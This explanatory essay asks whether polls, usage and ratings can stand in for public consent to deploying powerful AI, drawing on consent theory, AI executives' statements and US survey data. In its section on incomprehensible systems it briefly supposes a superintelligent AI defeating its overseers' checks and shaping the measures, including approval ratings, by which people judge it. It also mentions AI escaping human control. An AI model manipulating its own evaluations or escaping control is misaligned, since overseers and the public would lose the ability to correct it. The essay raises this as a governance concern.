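# Can Measured Public Approval Stand In for Consent to Deploy Powerful AI?

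## What the question asks

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and decide when to release them. Those systems affect many people who had no part in the decision. Critics and company leaders argue over whether the public has given permission for this, and over what would count as permission. One answer is measured approval, as shown by opinion polls, numbers of users, product ratings and the mood on social media. Another is that only organised deliberation or a vote would count.

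The argument reached American television on 16 November 2025, when Anderson Cooper reported from the headquarters of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 60 Minutes' *The President's Pardon, Anthropic, Chess Boxing* (2025). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Cooper he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making decisions about AI. Cooper asked, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" (Altman runs the rival company OpenAI.) Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one," an exchange that Rogelberg (2026) also quotes in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*. Congress had at that point passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their systems for safety, so the companies largely policed themselves, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Amodei favoured regulation. The libertarian magazine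 Reason (2025) objected that such rules would benefit only Anthropic and other rich incumbents, since newcomers could not afford to comply.

The argument resumed a year later. On 25 November 2026 the news site Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should hand some decisions over to superintelligent systems, and that leading AI executives were pushing back. Amodei denied wanting anyone to "surrender human free will" and said he had always wanted "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI (Nash, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’*). In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) replied that a legitimate process would start with whether to build the technology at all: "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." By 30 November the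 exchange with Cooper was back in the news. In the headline of *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, a column on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) conceded that no one had elected Amodei and promised to explain "Why That's OK".

Bolt's side of the argument can appeal to ordinary commercial practice. Nobody elects the head of a car company either, and firms launch new products every day without a public vote. Customers can decline to buy a product they dislike, and some people go further and treat the use of AI as consent to it. The other side starts with the people who never bought anything. Amodei told CBS that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. If he is right, a junior clerk who has never used a chatbot will feel the effects as much as the firm that pays for one, and the clerk can't avoid them by declining to buy. Torres (2026), in *The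 Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses the companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies "without the consent of the people".

### Public buy-in as a condition

One prominent proposal already makes public approval a formal condition for building powerful AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, launched the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Tens of thousands of others also signed.

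Both conditions would have to be met before the ban was lifted, so public buy-in works as a veto. The public could keep the ban in place by refusing, even if scientists reached a consensus, but its enthusiasm could not lift the ban while scientists remained divided.

The signatories do not explain how anyone would know that the veto had lapsed. They name no population, so it is unclear whether a majority of Americans could release a technology that would also reach India and Nigeria. They set no threshold for "strong" buy-in, which might mean 51% or 75%. They also do not specify what question to put to people, whether the public could change its mind once development had resumed, or who would announce that the condition had been met. The definition of superintelligence also varies slightly. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*,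 defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The paragraph of context that accompanies the Statement, which the blog thezvi reprinted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, has "essentially all" instead of "most". A member of the public could reasonably welcome a system that outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks but refuse one that does so at essentially all of them.

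A short public statement has to leave things out, and this one needed the support of people who agree on little else. The omission still matters, because the campaign's own publicity fills the gap with whatever is available. The institute released a US poll alongside the Statement and took the results as proof that buy-in was lacking. Hardin's announcement also criticizes companies for proceeding without "broad public consent", treating consent and buy-in as the same thing. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's co-founder and executive director, went furthest, treating the poll as a request for permission. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," Aguirre said, adding that the institute had asked and that people found it unacceptable.

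### What company leaders have promised

The heads of the two companies in Cooper's question both endorsed democratic decisions about AI during 2026. Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* on 26 April that society has to make the key decisions "via democratic processes", and that AI labs should not make them alone, but he named no process. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that his principle of "democratization" combines access to AI for everyone with a public role in decisions, which are separate things, and that it is unclear how the second would work while AI labs put millions into political lobbying. Rogelberg reports that Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political fund that favours AI regulation and opposes funds backed by OpenAI's investors. Each company would therefore be deferring to a political process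 that money from its own side of the industry is trying to influence.

Altman's document describes one working procedure, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. The company releases increasingly capable AI in steps, so that society can understand and adapt to each level of capability before the next arrives. Public reaction to a release may well shape the next one, but it comes too late to shape the release itself. Altman also promises to be transparent about any change in OpenAI's principles, which commits the company to informing people but not to asking them.

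Amodei has been more specific about who should decide, and vaguer about when. In September 2026 he called for the industry to slow down, arguing in PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published the same month, he wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". Lovely's complaint applies to this wording, because a say in how people use a technology is less than a say in whether it exists. When a CBS interviewer asked whether he would give the technology up to government, Amodei answered that he would want "the right combination of governments", because a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company. He was unsure about handing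 anything over, but he favoured some form of joint oversight by elected governments, which he expected to be "the work of years".

AI may develop too quickly for a process that takes years. Lovely notes that Amodei has also written that "powerful AI", by which he means something like a country of geniuses in a data centre, could arrive as early as 2027. In a podcast interview in February 2026, Amodei was open to representative governments having input into the document that sets out Claude's values, but said he would not do it today because legislatures are so slow. Much of the appeal of measured approval is its speed. A polling firm can question a thousand people in a few days and a company can check its own user ratings every hour, whereas a treaty between governments takes most of a decade, if they agree on one at all.

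The word "democratic" has also been used in several senses. *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* (Stan, 2026) describes Altman using it for a contest between democracies and authoritarian governments. Amodei used it for openness in a June 2026 essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he regards honesty about real risks as democratic accountability working as it should. In August Altman told an interviewer that "people" should "deeply control the future", which TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* connects with his worry about a few powerful companies. These are all respectable uses, but a country could lead the race to develop AI, give every citizen an AI subscription and publish every known risk without asking its citizens whether to go ahead.

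### Approval, consent, legitimacy and deployment

A patient can like her surgeon without having agreed to an operation. She may have given him five stars on a review site and recommended him to her sister, but he still may not operate on her. She has shown approval, a favourable attitude that someone reports or displays, whether or not anyone has asked for permission. She has not given consent, an act by which a person gives permission and so changes what others may do to them. Signing the consent form turns what would have been an assault into medical treatment, though her opinion of the surgeon may not have changed.

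People can also give consent to someone they barely approve of. Another patient finds the same surgeon arrogant and dreads the operation, but signs the consent form because the alternative is worse.

The example also helps in assessing Aguirre's claim that a poll had put the matter to humanity. If nine in ten patients on a ward say they do not want an operation, a surgeon who claims that they have all agreed to it is almost certainly wrong. If nine in ten say they do want it, the surgeon can expect many of them to consent when asked, but none has done so yet. A poll may thus be decent evidence that permission is missing but poor evidence that anyone has given it. The Future of Life Institute used its poll to argue that permission is missing, which is easier to defend than a company's use of a favourable poll as its licence to proceed would be.

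Surgery is a simple case because it happens to one person, who can refuse. Deployment means putting an AI system into use where it affects people, including people who do not use it, and it is rarely that simple. It is more like a hospital board's decision to close the emergency department and open a new one across town. The board cannot get a signature from everyone who might someday need emergency care, and it could never move anything if each resident had a veto. People instead ask whether the board had legitimacy, which is the right to make a decision that binds others, including those who disagree. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that the decider has that right, and the belief can be wrong in either direction. Residents may accept the decision of a board that seized its powers improperly, or be angry at a board that followed every rule.

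A company might get permission for a deployment in two ways. Each affected person might consent, which looks impossible for a system that affects hundreds of millions of people, or a legitimate body might decide on everyone's behalf. The obvious candidate is an elected legislature, whose laws settle the matter in most areas of life. Other mechanisms attract interest where legislatures have not acted, or where people doubt that their representatives speak for them on this subject.

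### Four mechanisms and three tests

Lovely asked Amodei whether any public, given a citizens' assembly or a referendum on the scale of Brexit, would allow AI systems to improve themselves without human help. Citizens' assemblies and referendums are two of the four mechanisms that come up most often. The other two are cheaper and already used daily.

- Opinion polls put the same questions to a sample of people and use the answers to estimate what the whole population thinks. They are quick, and a well-drawn sample of a thousand or so can describe a large country with fair accuracy.
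- Approval signals are running measures of favour, such as user ratings, adoption figures or a score for the sentiment of posts on social media. They update constantly and cost the company almost nothing, since people produce them in the course of doing something else.
- Mini-publics are groups of ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who learn about an issue and discuss it. A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets over several days and writes recommendations, and the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang have argued for a global one on AI.
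- Referendums put a specific question to the whole electorate. Depending on the law that sets one up, the result either binds the government or merely advises it.

Three tests can be used to compare the mechanisms. The first is whether the mechanism measures what people want. This is hard to do because many people have no settled view on a subject as new as superintelligence but will answer a pollster anyway. It also requires deciding whether to count what people want today or what they would want after learning the facts and hearing the main arguments. Lovely's confident prediction that the public would vote no is about one or the other, and the two might differ.

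The second test is whether someone can fake the result. People have no reason to tamper with a measure that nobody acts on. But if a favourable result allows a product launch worth billions, the company has a strong reason to produce that result, and its rivals and opponents have reason to spoil it. A company could fake approval by inventing responses, wording a question to suit itself, choosing whom to ask, or designing the product so that people seem to like it more than they do.

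The third test is whether the mechanism authorises anyone to act. Suppose a hospital's satisfaction survey is perfectly accurate and impossible to rig, and 98% of patients report that they are delighted. The surgeon still needs the next patient's signed consent. By contrast, a binding referendum can authorise a government to act even when the campaign was full of falsehoods and half the voters regret the outcome within a year.

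## What consent requires, and whether approval can supply it

A signature on a surgeon's consent form does not give permission if the patient was sedated when she signed, if the surgeon lied about the operation, or if her brother signed for her without authority. Accounts of consent differ in detail, but most require that, besides signing or otherwise agreeing, the person knows the relevant facts, chooses voluntarily, agrees to something specific, can change her mind, and is the one whose rights are at stake.

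Suppose a poll accurately finds that 70% of adults in a country approve of a company's plan to release an AI agent that can run a small business without supervision. That approval must still meet each of these conditions to count as consent.

Approval is hard to treat as consent because consent requires an act. A. John Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, defines consent as intentionally giving someone else a special right to act where normally only the consenter is free to act. He writes that a mere attitude of approval is "completely irrelevant" to a citizen's rights and obligations. Answering a pollster is an act, but under the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's definition, given in *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, behaviour is consent only if the person believes it will change another's rights or duties and expects observers to understand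 it that way. A poll respondent believes she is telling a stranger her opinion. She might well answer differently if the pollster warned her that the company would treat a yes as permission.

A respondent can be informed without knowing everything about the agent. David Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, gives the example of lending a car. The lender's consent is probably valid if the borrower secretly plans to change the radio station, but arguably not if the borrower has no driver's licence. A respondent who does not know how often the agent loses its owners' money is like a lender who does not know that the borrower has no licence. The 70% figure does not measure what respondents knew, and with a new system even the developer may not know the failure rate.

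Polls do better on voluntariness, since nobody threatens the respondents. But answering freely doesn't give respondents a free choice about the release, which will reach even those who said no. Some of the 70% may approve only because they think the release is coming anyway.

Consent applies to a specific act. Permission to remove a patient's appendix does not cover the gall bladder, and approval of "AI" in general does not cover any particular product. A poll can be fairly specific if it asks about one system doing one kind of work, but its results go out of date when the company updates the model.

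Withdrawing consent is harder to arrange, because even if approval fell to 40% in a month, nothing would oblige the company to stop. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that democratic legitimacy depends partly on citizens' ability to revoke consent, and so proposes letting the public raise problems collectively once a system is in use. Some releases can't be undone, such as a published model that anyone can copy. People can still consent to something irreversible, as patients do to some operations, but whether their consent is valid then depends more on what they knew beforehand.

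Finally, the 70% who approve cannot consent for the 30% who do not, and nobody appointed the people in the sample to act for everyone else. A pollster could brief respondents, describe a single product and repeat the survey every month, but the answers would still be opinions from people with no power to give permission for others.

### Silence and use

If almost nobody has expressly agreed to a deployment, its defenders can argue that people have agreed in some other way. John Locke made this argument about the state in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He held that only a person's own consent could subject them to political power, but most people have never sworn allegiance to anyone. He argued that people can also consent tacitly, through their conduct. Anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its highways has tacitly consented to its government,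 and must obey its laws for as long as they do so. The claim that people consent to AI by using it has the same structure.

David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), denied that a poor artisan with no foreign language and no savings consents to his government by staying in the country. He compared the artisan to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would drown if he left, and who therefore does not consent to the captain's rule by remaining. Hume thought that conduct could imply consent only where people believed that they had a choice. He also saw that people may gladly accept a decision they did not make. At the Revolution of 1688, he wrote, a majority of seven hundred men changed the royal succession for nearly ten million people. Hume did not doubt that most of the ten million "acquiesced willingly", and a poll in 1690 might have found 70% approval, but nobody had left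 the decision to them.

Simmons agrees that silence can sometimes give consent. In his example, a chairman tells the board that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, and the chairman thereby gains a right to move the meeting. Simmons sets five conditions for this:

- People know that their consent is in question.
- They have a reasonable period in which to object, and know how to do it.
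- They know when that period ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting will not cost them dearly.

If the chairman asked objectors to signal by cutting off an arm at the elbow, their silence would mean nothing.

An AI company could meet these conditions with its own customers. If it announced new terms, gave a month's notice and made it easy to close an account, continued use might count as tacit consent to the way it treats those customers. It has no comparable arrangement with the public. A junior clerk whose employer buys the system is never asked for objections, and she could lose her job for raising one. Simmons also considers whether a state could make residence count as consent by formally offering everyone the choice to emigrate, and even paying the fares of the poor. He doubts it, because emigrants would have to leave behind their home, family and friends. People who object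 to a worldwide technology are in a worse position, because they could not escape it by emigrating.

Tacit consent has modern defenders. In *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, Davis (2017) argues against Simmons that we should read Locke as a lawyer would, treating tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent that evidence can rebut. In *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, Cíbik (2022) drops Locke's appeal to residence and defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. Both versions are more plausible than Locke's, but active dissent from AI is easy to find. More than 133,000 people have signed the Statement on Superintelligence, according to Rost (2026) in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. A defender could still presume that the billions who have not signed agree, but many of them have never heard of the Statement or the systems it concerns.

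Simmons has a better explanation of why use seems to matter. Someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's rulings without having agreed to, because it would be unfair to enjoy the game and reject its rules. Someone who benefits from an AI product may likewise owe something to the people who make it possible. That would be a duty of fairness, and it would give the company no rights over people who never used the product.

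### What people would agree to, or should

Hypothetical consent depends on what people would agree to under suitable conditions, rather than what they actually agreed to. Its best-known version is John Rawls's original position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes as a general agreement among free and equal persons on the terms of social cooperation. The parties choose basic principles of justice without knowing their own talents, tastes or convictions, so none can tailor the principles to suit themselves. Rawls argued that they would choose the largest equal liberty for everyone and allow inequalities only where these benefited the worst-off.

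Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose that on Monday he does not know the value of a painting he owns, and would sell it for $100 if anyone asked. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A court could not fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have accepted an offer that nobody made. It would likewise be unfair to hold the public to the approval it would have given an AI system before learning what the system could do.

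Rawls's answer, which Dworkin quotes, is that the imagined agreement does not need to bind anyone, because its conditions are ones that "we do in fact accept", or that reflection could persuade us to accept. Imagining the choice helps people work out what those conditions imply. Dworkin's example of a poker game shows that this answer no longer relies on the agreement as a justification. Two players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One proposes throwing in the hand and says that the other would have agreed to this rule before the game. This is a way of saying that the rule is fair and sensible, and its fairness justifies following it. When a company says that people would accept its product if they understood it, the company is in effect claiming that the product is good for them. It has to defend that claim, and citing an imagined agreement does not help.

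In Estlund's theory of normative consent, authority depends on what people ought to agree to. Ordinary consent theory treats consent as void if it was forced, but treats every refusal as valid, however bad the reason for it. Estlund questions this asymmetry. He imagines a flight attendant who is helping the injured after a plane crash and tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says. Joe would be wrong to refuse, but if he did, a strict consent theorist would have to say that he had escaped her authority by behaving despicably. Estlund finds this implausible and concludes that the refusal is void, so Joe is under her authority as if he had agreed. She keeps that authority even if she makes modest mistakes. If she sends him for bandages when it would be wiser to secure fresh water, he should normally still fetch the bandages.

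Estlund himself raises a serious difficulty, which is that a person may be wrong to refuse someone's touch, yet the other person still may not touch her. He has since suggested that people have a weightier interest in not being interfered with than in not having duties, so a wrongful refusal might block interference without blocking authority. He admits that this distinction needs a deeper explanation. Edmundson (2011) argues more broadly in *Consent & Its Cousins* that theories such as Estlund's can claim too few of the special virtues consent has in everyday dealings to justify political obligation. Estlund answered him and three other critics in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*. Estlund's 2005 article responds to general unease about imaginary agreements by arguing that ordinary consent theory has its own fictions, since it treats a coerced yes as if it had never happened.

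An AI company could compare its opponents to Joe by arguing that they are delaying medical advances that would save lives. It would then have to show that their refusal is wrong, which a 70% majority on the other side does not prove. The 30% may have read the same safety research and reached a defensible conclusion. The company also wants to do something that affects these people, which is closer to touching them than to commanding them, and even Estlund thinks a wrongful refusal is often still binding in such cases.

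### From unanimity to a fair procedure

Locke saw that requiring unanimity would paralyse a whole community, just as it would the hospital board. Illness and business keep people away from the assembly, and those who attend have different opinions and interests. Unanimity is even less likely for a technology that affects the whole world. Even if one person in a million refused, there would still be about 8,000 refusals.

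*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a society in which a strong taboo forbids any autonomous artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks) from affecting people in ways they have not consented to in advance. AGI systems may suggest actions for a human to approve and take responsibility for, or act inside closed settings, but they may not operate robots in public or post to social media unsupervised. The rule is coherent, but it secures consent by forbidding most of what deployment involves.

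Locke argued that people who form a political community all agree, at the start, to accept the decisions of the majority. Simmons points out that this fits badly with the idea that only personal consent can bind anyone. At best the original agreement bound the people who made it, none of whom are alive today. Simmons doubts that even voting is normally consent, because the average voter does not intend to consent to anything. If he is right, the authority of a democratic decision has to come from something other than consent.

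Many democratic theorists think authority comes from fair procedures. Rost summarises the philosopher Thomas Christiano's account, in which institutions have authority because they treat people as equals in ways they can recognise. The losers in a fair vote did not agree to the result, but their votes counted as much as the winners' did, they had a chance to persuade others, and they can try to reverse the decision later. A poll gives people much less, since most are never asked and those who are have no reason to think that anything depends on their answer.

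Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, apply this standard to the decision whether to build AGI. They argue that guardrails are not enough and that the pursuit of AGI needs a "democratic greenlight". They cite human cloning as evidence that societies can decline to develop a technology. They welcome AI labs' efforts to gather public input, but distinguish input from control, because a company that invites input has already decided which questions are open.

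A company might argue that it already has permission, because elected legislatures could ban its products and have chosen not to. This argument is stronger than any appeal to the public's silence, because legislators know about the issue and can easily object. But their silence is still weaker evidence of consent than silence at Simmons's board meeting. No one has told Congress that its silence by a certain date will count as permission, and a legislature may fail to act because it is deadlocked or has not yet taken up the subject.

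### Counting preferences and testing reasons

Democratic theorists disagree about what a fair procedure should do with people's opinions. Aggregative accounts count preferences as they are and give each one equal weight. Their merit is that no one can dismiss other people's wishes as too ignorant to count. They also fit polling better than other views of democracy do, and George Gallup, the pioneer of opinion polls, thought that polls could give governments a continuous mandate. But polls usually ask about one thing at a time, and respondents, unlike a legislature, do not have to choose between conflicting aims. The same majority may want an AI system released by Christmas and two years of safety tests before release.

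Deliberative accounts hold that a decision gets its legitimacy from the exchange of reasons that leads to it. In Rost's summary, Jürgen Habermas requires that people be able to trace legitimate law back to communication among free and equal citizens. For Joshua Cohen, an outcome is legitimate if equals could reach free and reasoned agreement on it. If most of the 70% approve of the business agent because they falsely believe that its maker must pay for any losses, an aggregative count still includes them. A deliberative procedure would expose the mistake and then measure how many people still approved.

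Cohen's "could" is open to Dworkin's objection, because an agreement that people could reach is not one that they have reached. Deliberative democrats can reply that the ideal is a standard for judging real discussions, which end in real votes. But discussion among millions is hard to organise, and confident speakers may dominate it. A mini-public could deliberate instead, but the political theorist Cristina Lafont objects that everyone else must then defer to conclusions they had no part in reaching.

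### Grave risks to a minority

Even a perfectly fair vote cannot authorize everything. Locke thought that people could not consent to their own enslavement, because they did not have that power over their own lives. If the majority's authority comes from powers that its members handed over, it cannot include a power that none of them had. Estlund notes that most major consent theorists accepted some inalienable rights of this kind.

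Risk is more complicated than slavery, because people do have the right to risk their own lives. A test pilot may accept a one in a hundred chance of dying on a flight, but she may not take along passengers who have declined to go, even if most people on the airfield vote for it. Suppose a town of 1,000 votes 700 to 300 for a chemical plant that will raise most incomes, and that 50 of the 300 live downwind and face a serious danger of poisoning. Someone who saw only the 70% result would not know that the whole danger falls on 5% of the town. The majority can decide many things, including whether the town wants a plant, but it cannot give up the downwind residents' claim not to be poisoned. In many countries, those residents could take that claim to court however large the majority was.

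Requiring consent cannot mean giving each person a veto over every risk, or nobody could build a road. Whether someone's refusal should block a risk depends on how grave the danger is, whether the people exposed to it can avoid it, whether they share in the benefits, and whether anyone will compensate them. Compensation is useless against the worst outcomes people fear from AI. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that developing AGI would very probably lead to a loss of human control or to runaway superintelligence. If he is right, a majority that votes to proceed risks the lives of everyone who voted no, but if the danger is negligible, the vote is an ordinary policy choice. So people who disagree about the size of the risk will also disagree about whether a majority may settle the matter, and a poll showing that 70% feel safe does not establish how large the risk is.

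### Who has to be asked

The 70% in the imaginary poll were adults in one country. A company might prefer to ask its users, who have chosen the product and probably like it. Aguirre thinks the group should be far larger and complains that nearly all of humanity has been left out of the discussion about AGI.

A vote cannot settle who should vote, because someone would first have to decide who could take part in that vote. The political theorist Robert Goodin examined this problem in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). The natural rule of including everyone affected by a decision is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which in turn depends on who the voters are. For example, an American vote to keep an AI system inside the United States might hardly affect Nigerians, but a vote to release it worldwide would affect them a great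 deal, and by then it would be too late to include them. Goodin concluded that the rule makes sense only if it includes everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for many questions means nearly everyone on Earth. Where such a wide vote is impractical, a community can limit what it does to outsiders or compensate them for it. On a smaller scale, the standard of free, prior and informed consent gives indigenous peoples a say over projects on their land that a national majority may want.

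Future people cannot vote. Locke denied that a father could "by any compact whatsoever, bind his children or posterity", since the child will one day be as free as he is. Hume thought that some binding was unavoidable because generations overlap, so each newcomer arrives under rules that others have made. The two views are easier to reconcile when later generations can reverse a decision, because they still have a choice. If a deployed AI escaped human control, they would lose that choice, and on Locke's view nobody now alive has the authority to take it from them.

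### Systems that people cannot understand

All these theories assume that people can judge what they are authorising. Rost argues that much of political theory depends on this assumption without stating it. He or she imagines a superintelligent system with binding but limited authority in government, and assesses the arrangement for legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, freedom from domination, limits on scope and resilience.

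Central banks show how such tests normally work. Few legislators could run one, but they can see the inflation rate, summon the governor to explain it and appoint a replacement. If the bank's reasoning is obscure, the other checks still work. Rost argues that these checks would all fail together for a system far more capable than its overseers, because they all depend on the overseers being able to evaluate what the system does. Rost finds structural failures on four of the six tests and argues that two of these, legitimacy and domination, require new theory, not just better institutions.

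Rost distinguishes two reasons why people may be unable to follow a system's reasoning. The first is opacity, which Rost thinks research or disclosure may cure. For example, Wisconsin courts used a sentencing tool called COMPAS whose workings were a trade secret, but its developer could have explained them. The second is incomprehensibility, which is worse because people could inspect every step and still not be able to follow the argument. One might object that the conclusion is circular, since a system defined as beyond public understanding will always fail a test that requires such understanding. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, and that the failure exposes an assumption political theorists had never needed to defend.

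A superintelligent governor is very different from a chatbot release, but the argument bears on informed consent because people often agree to things they do not understand. Few patients could explain how an anaesthetic works, so they rely on its safety record. Rost accepts that a track record can support authority as long as people can assess it independently. But a sufficiently capable system might be able to predict and shape the measures people use to judge it, including its approval rating.

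### Approval as evidence

Dworkin allows that what a person would have agreed to matters in one kind of case. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think he would accept a transfusion, the doctor may give him one. The fact that he would have accepted still justifies the transfusion even if he later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns the decision. He was inclined to accept it at the time, so he lost nothing by not being asked. Simmons similarly says that an act can show that someone would have consented if asked, but he insists that such an act is not itself consent.

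Measured approval is most defensible as evidence of this kind. Suppose that large majorities have wanted a particular AI system for years and know its main dangers, and that the people most exposed to those dangers favour it as much as everyone else. A government could then reasonably expect a vote to go the same way. In an emergency that left no time for a vote, the evidence might justify going ahead, as it did for the doctor. But the doctor had to rely on evidence because the patient could not speak. The public can answer, and most AI releases take months to prepare, so someone with the authority to ask the public could do so.

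## Opinion polls on AI

In *The Pulse of Democracy* (1940), George Gallup and Saul Rae argued that governments no longer had to wait for an election to learn what people wanted. The British writer James Bryce had imagined a stage of democracy in which rulers would know the majority's will at all times, but he could not see how they would discover it. Gallup and Rae thought they could do so by polling a few thousand people chosen to resemble the electorate, who could answer a question within days. Gallup called this a "sampling referendum". Before such polls, lawmakers had judged public opinion from newspapers, letters and lobbyists, which gave organised groups more weight than ordinary people.

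The best argument for polling on AI is still that a poll is one of the few places where a junior clerk's opinion counts as much as a chief executive's.

The political scientist Lindsay Rogers argued in *The Pollsters* (1949) that a sample of strangers cannot replace legislators, who are supposed to argue, compromise and answer for the result. He wrote that George Gallup was listening to democracy's "baby talk" instead of taking its pulse, and complained that polls counted a passing impression the same as a firm conviction.

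Herbert Blumer, a sociologist, objected in 1948 that pollsters treat society as a collection of separate individuals. He argued that the opinion that affects decisions forms within and between groups, such as unions, churches and businesses, some of which have far more influence than others. Blumer accepted that polls could predict elections, since voters also act separately and each has one ballot, but he doubted that legislators could learn public opinion on a policy from them. A defender of Gallup can reply that polls are meant to correct the unequal influence of groups.

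In his 1972 lecture "Public opinion does not exist", the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu said pollsters assume that everyone has an opinion, that all opinions are worth the same, and that everyone agrees on which questions are worth asking. Companies, campaigners and newspapers pay for most polls on AI, so they choose the questions. A newspaper can, for example, ask people how fast AI should develop without asking whether they want it at all.

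### What Americans think of AI

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Max Roser (2026), an economist and founder of the website Our World in Data, compared five recent US surveys to find a result that held despite differences in wording. All five used probability samples, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection, and all five found more negative views than positive ones. In a March survey by Quinnipiac University, for example, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm.

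The gap between concern and excitement was widest in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults by Pew Research Center (2026). When asked how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel, 52% said more concerned than excited, 9% said more excited than concerned, and 37% said equally concerned and excited.

That middle answer greatly affects how much support AI appears to have. In an October Ipsos poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, with almost no one in between, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The favourable share was more than four times Pew's, but the unfavourable share was only five points higher. The comparison is rough, because being concerned about AI is different from calling it bad. Still, it suggests that most people who take a middle answer lean towards AI when they have to choose. A company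 that wanted to show public support would therefore leave out the middle answer.

Not every group was negative in every survey. In the Ipsos poll, 51% of Republicans called AI good for society and 47% called it bad.

Answers about the speed of AI development are steadier. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that in the latest survey by the polling centre AP-NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* gives 63% for "too quickly" in February 2026. Pew also offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose. This option seems to have reduced the shares for the other two answers but not for "too fast". YouGov (2026) found 65% in a survey at the end of May, down from 71% on a similar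 question three weeks earlier. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports six in ten among registered voters.

People who think AI development is moving too fast do not necessarily want it to stop. The 64% includes people who would ban new AI systems and people who would be satisfied with a few months' delay.

American opinion is also a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. In Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covered 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while those in Europe and North America were more nervous. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier research and found that people in China and India were often more positive than people in the United States and Britain, and that there was very little research on the Global South. If a worldwide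 release needs the approval of the people it reaches, there is still little polling to show whether it has that approval.

### The Future of Life Institute's poll

Anthony Aguirre claimed that his institute had asked humanity about superintelligence and that people found it unacceptable. His claim rests on a survey of 2,000 American adults, which the communications firm Bryson Gillette carried out between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) concludes that the public's preference for strong, independent oversight is "a clear mandate". Gallup made the same kind of claim for polls in general.

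The best-known figure is the 64% who want companies either to hold off building superhuman AI until there is proof that people can control it safely, or never to build it. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 30% chose "never", which leaves about 34% who would allow development after someone had confirmed that the technology could be controlled and made safe. The firm labelled both groups "not bought in", another 16% "ambiguous" and 16% "bought in".

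Hardin described the 64% as wanting scientific agreement on safety first, but nearly half of them had chosen "never", so the description understates the outright opposition the poll found. But the conditional answer is easy to accept, because few people would want an uncontrollable system and the answer doesn't specify who must confirm that the system is safe. Someone who trusts OpenAI's own safety tests could choose it as sincerely as someone who wants an international treaty.

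Hardin also wrote that only 5% support "the current status quo of unregulated development", but those respondents had taken the more extreme position that the technology should be developed "as quickly as possible". Someone happy with how AI companies work now might instead have chosen development through normal business processes. Bryson Gillette counted both answers as "bought in", and their combined 16% is a better estimate of support for the status quo on superhuman AI, though still a small minority. For expert-level AI (systems that match skilled professionals across many tasks), the firm's summary puts the "bought in" share at just under one in ten, but its detailed breakdown puts it at 17%.

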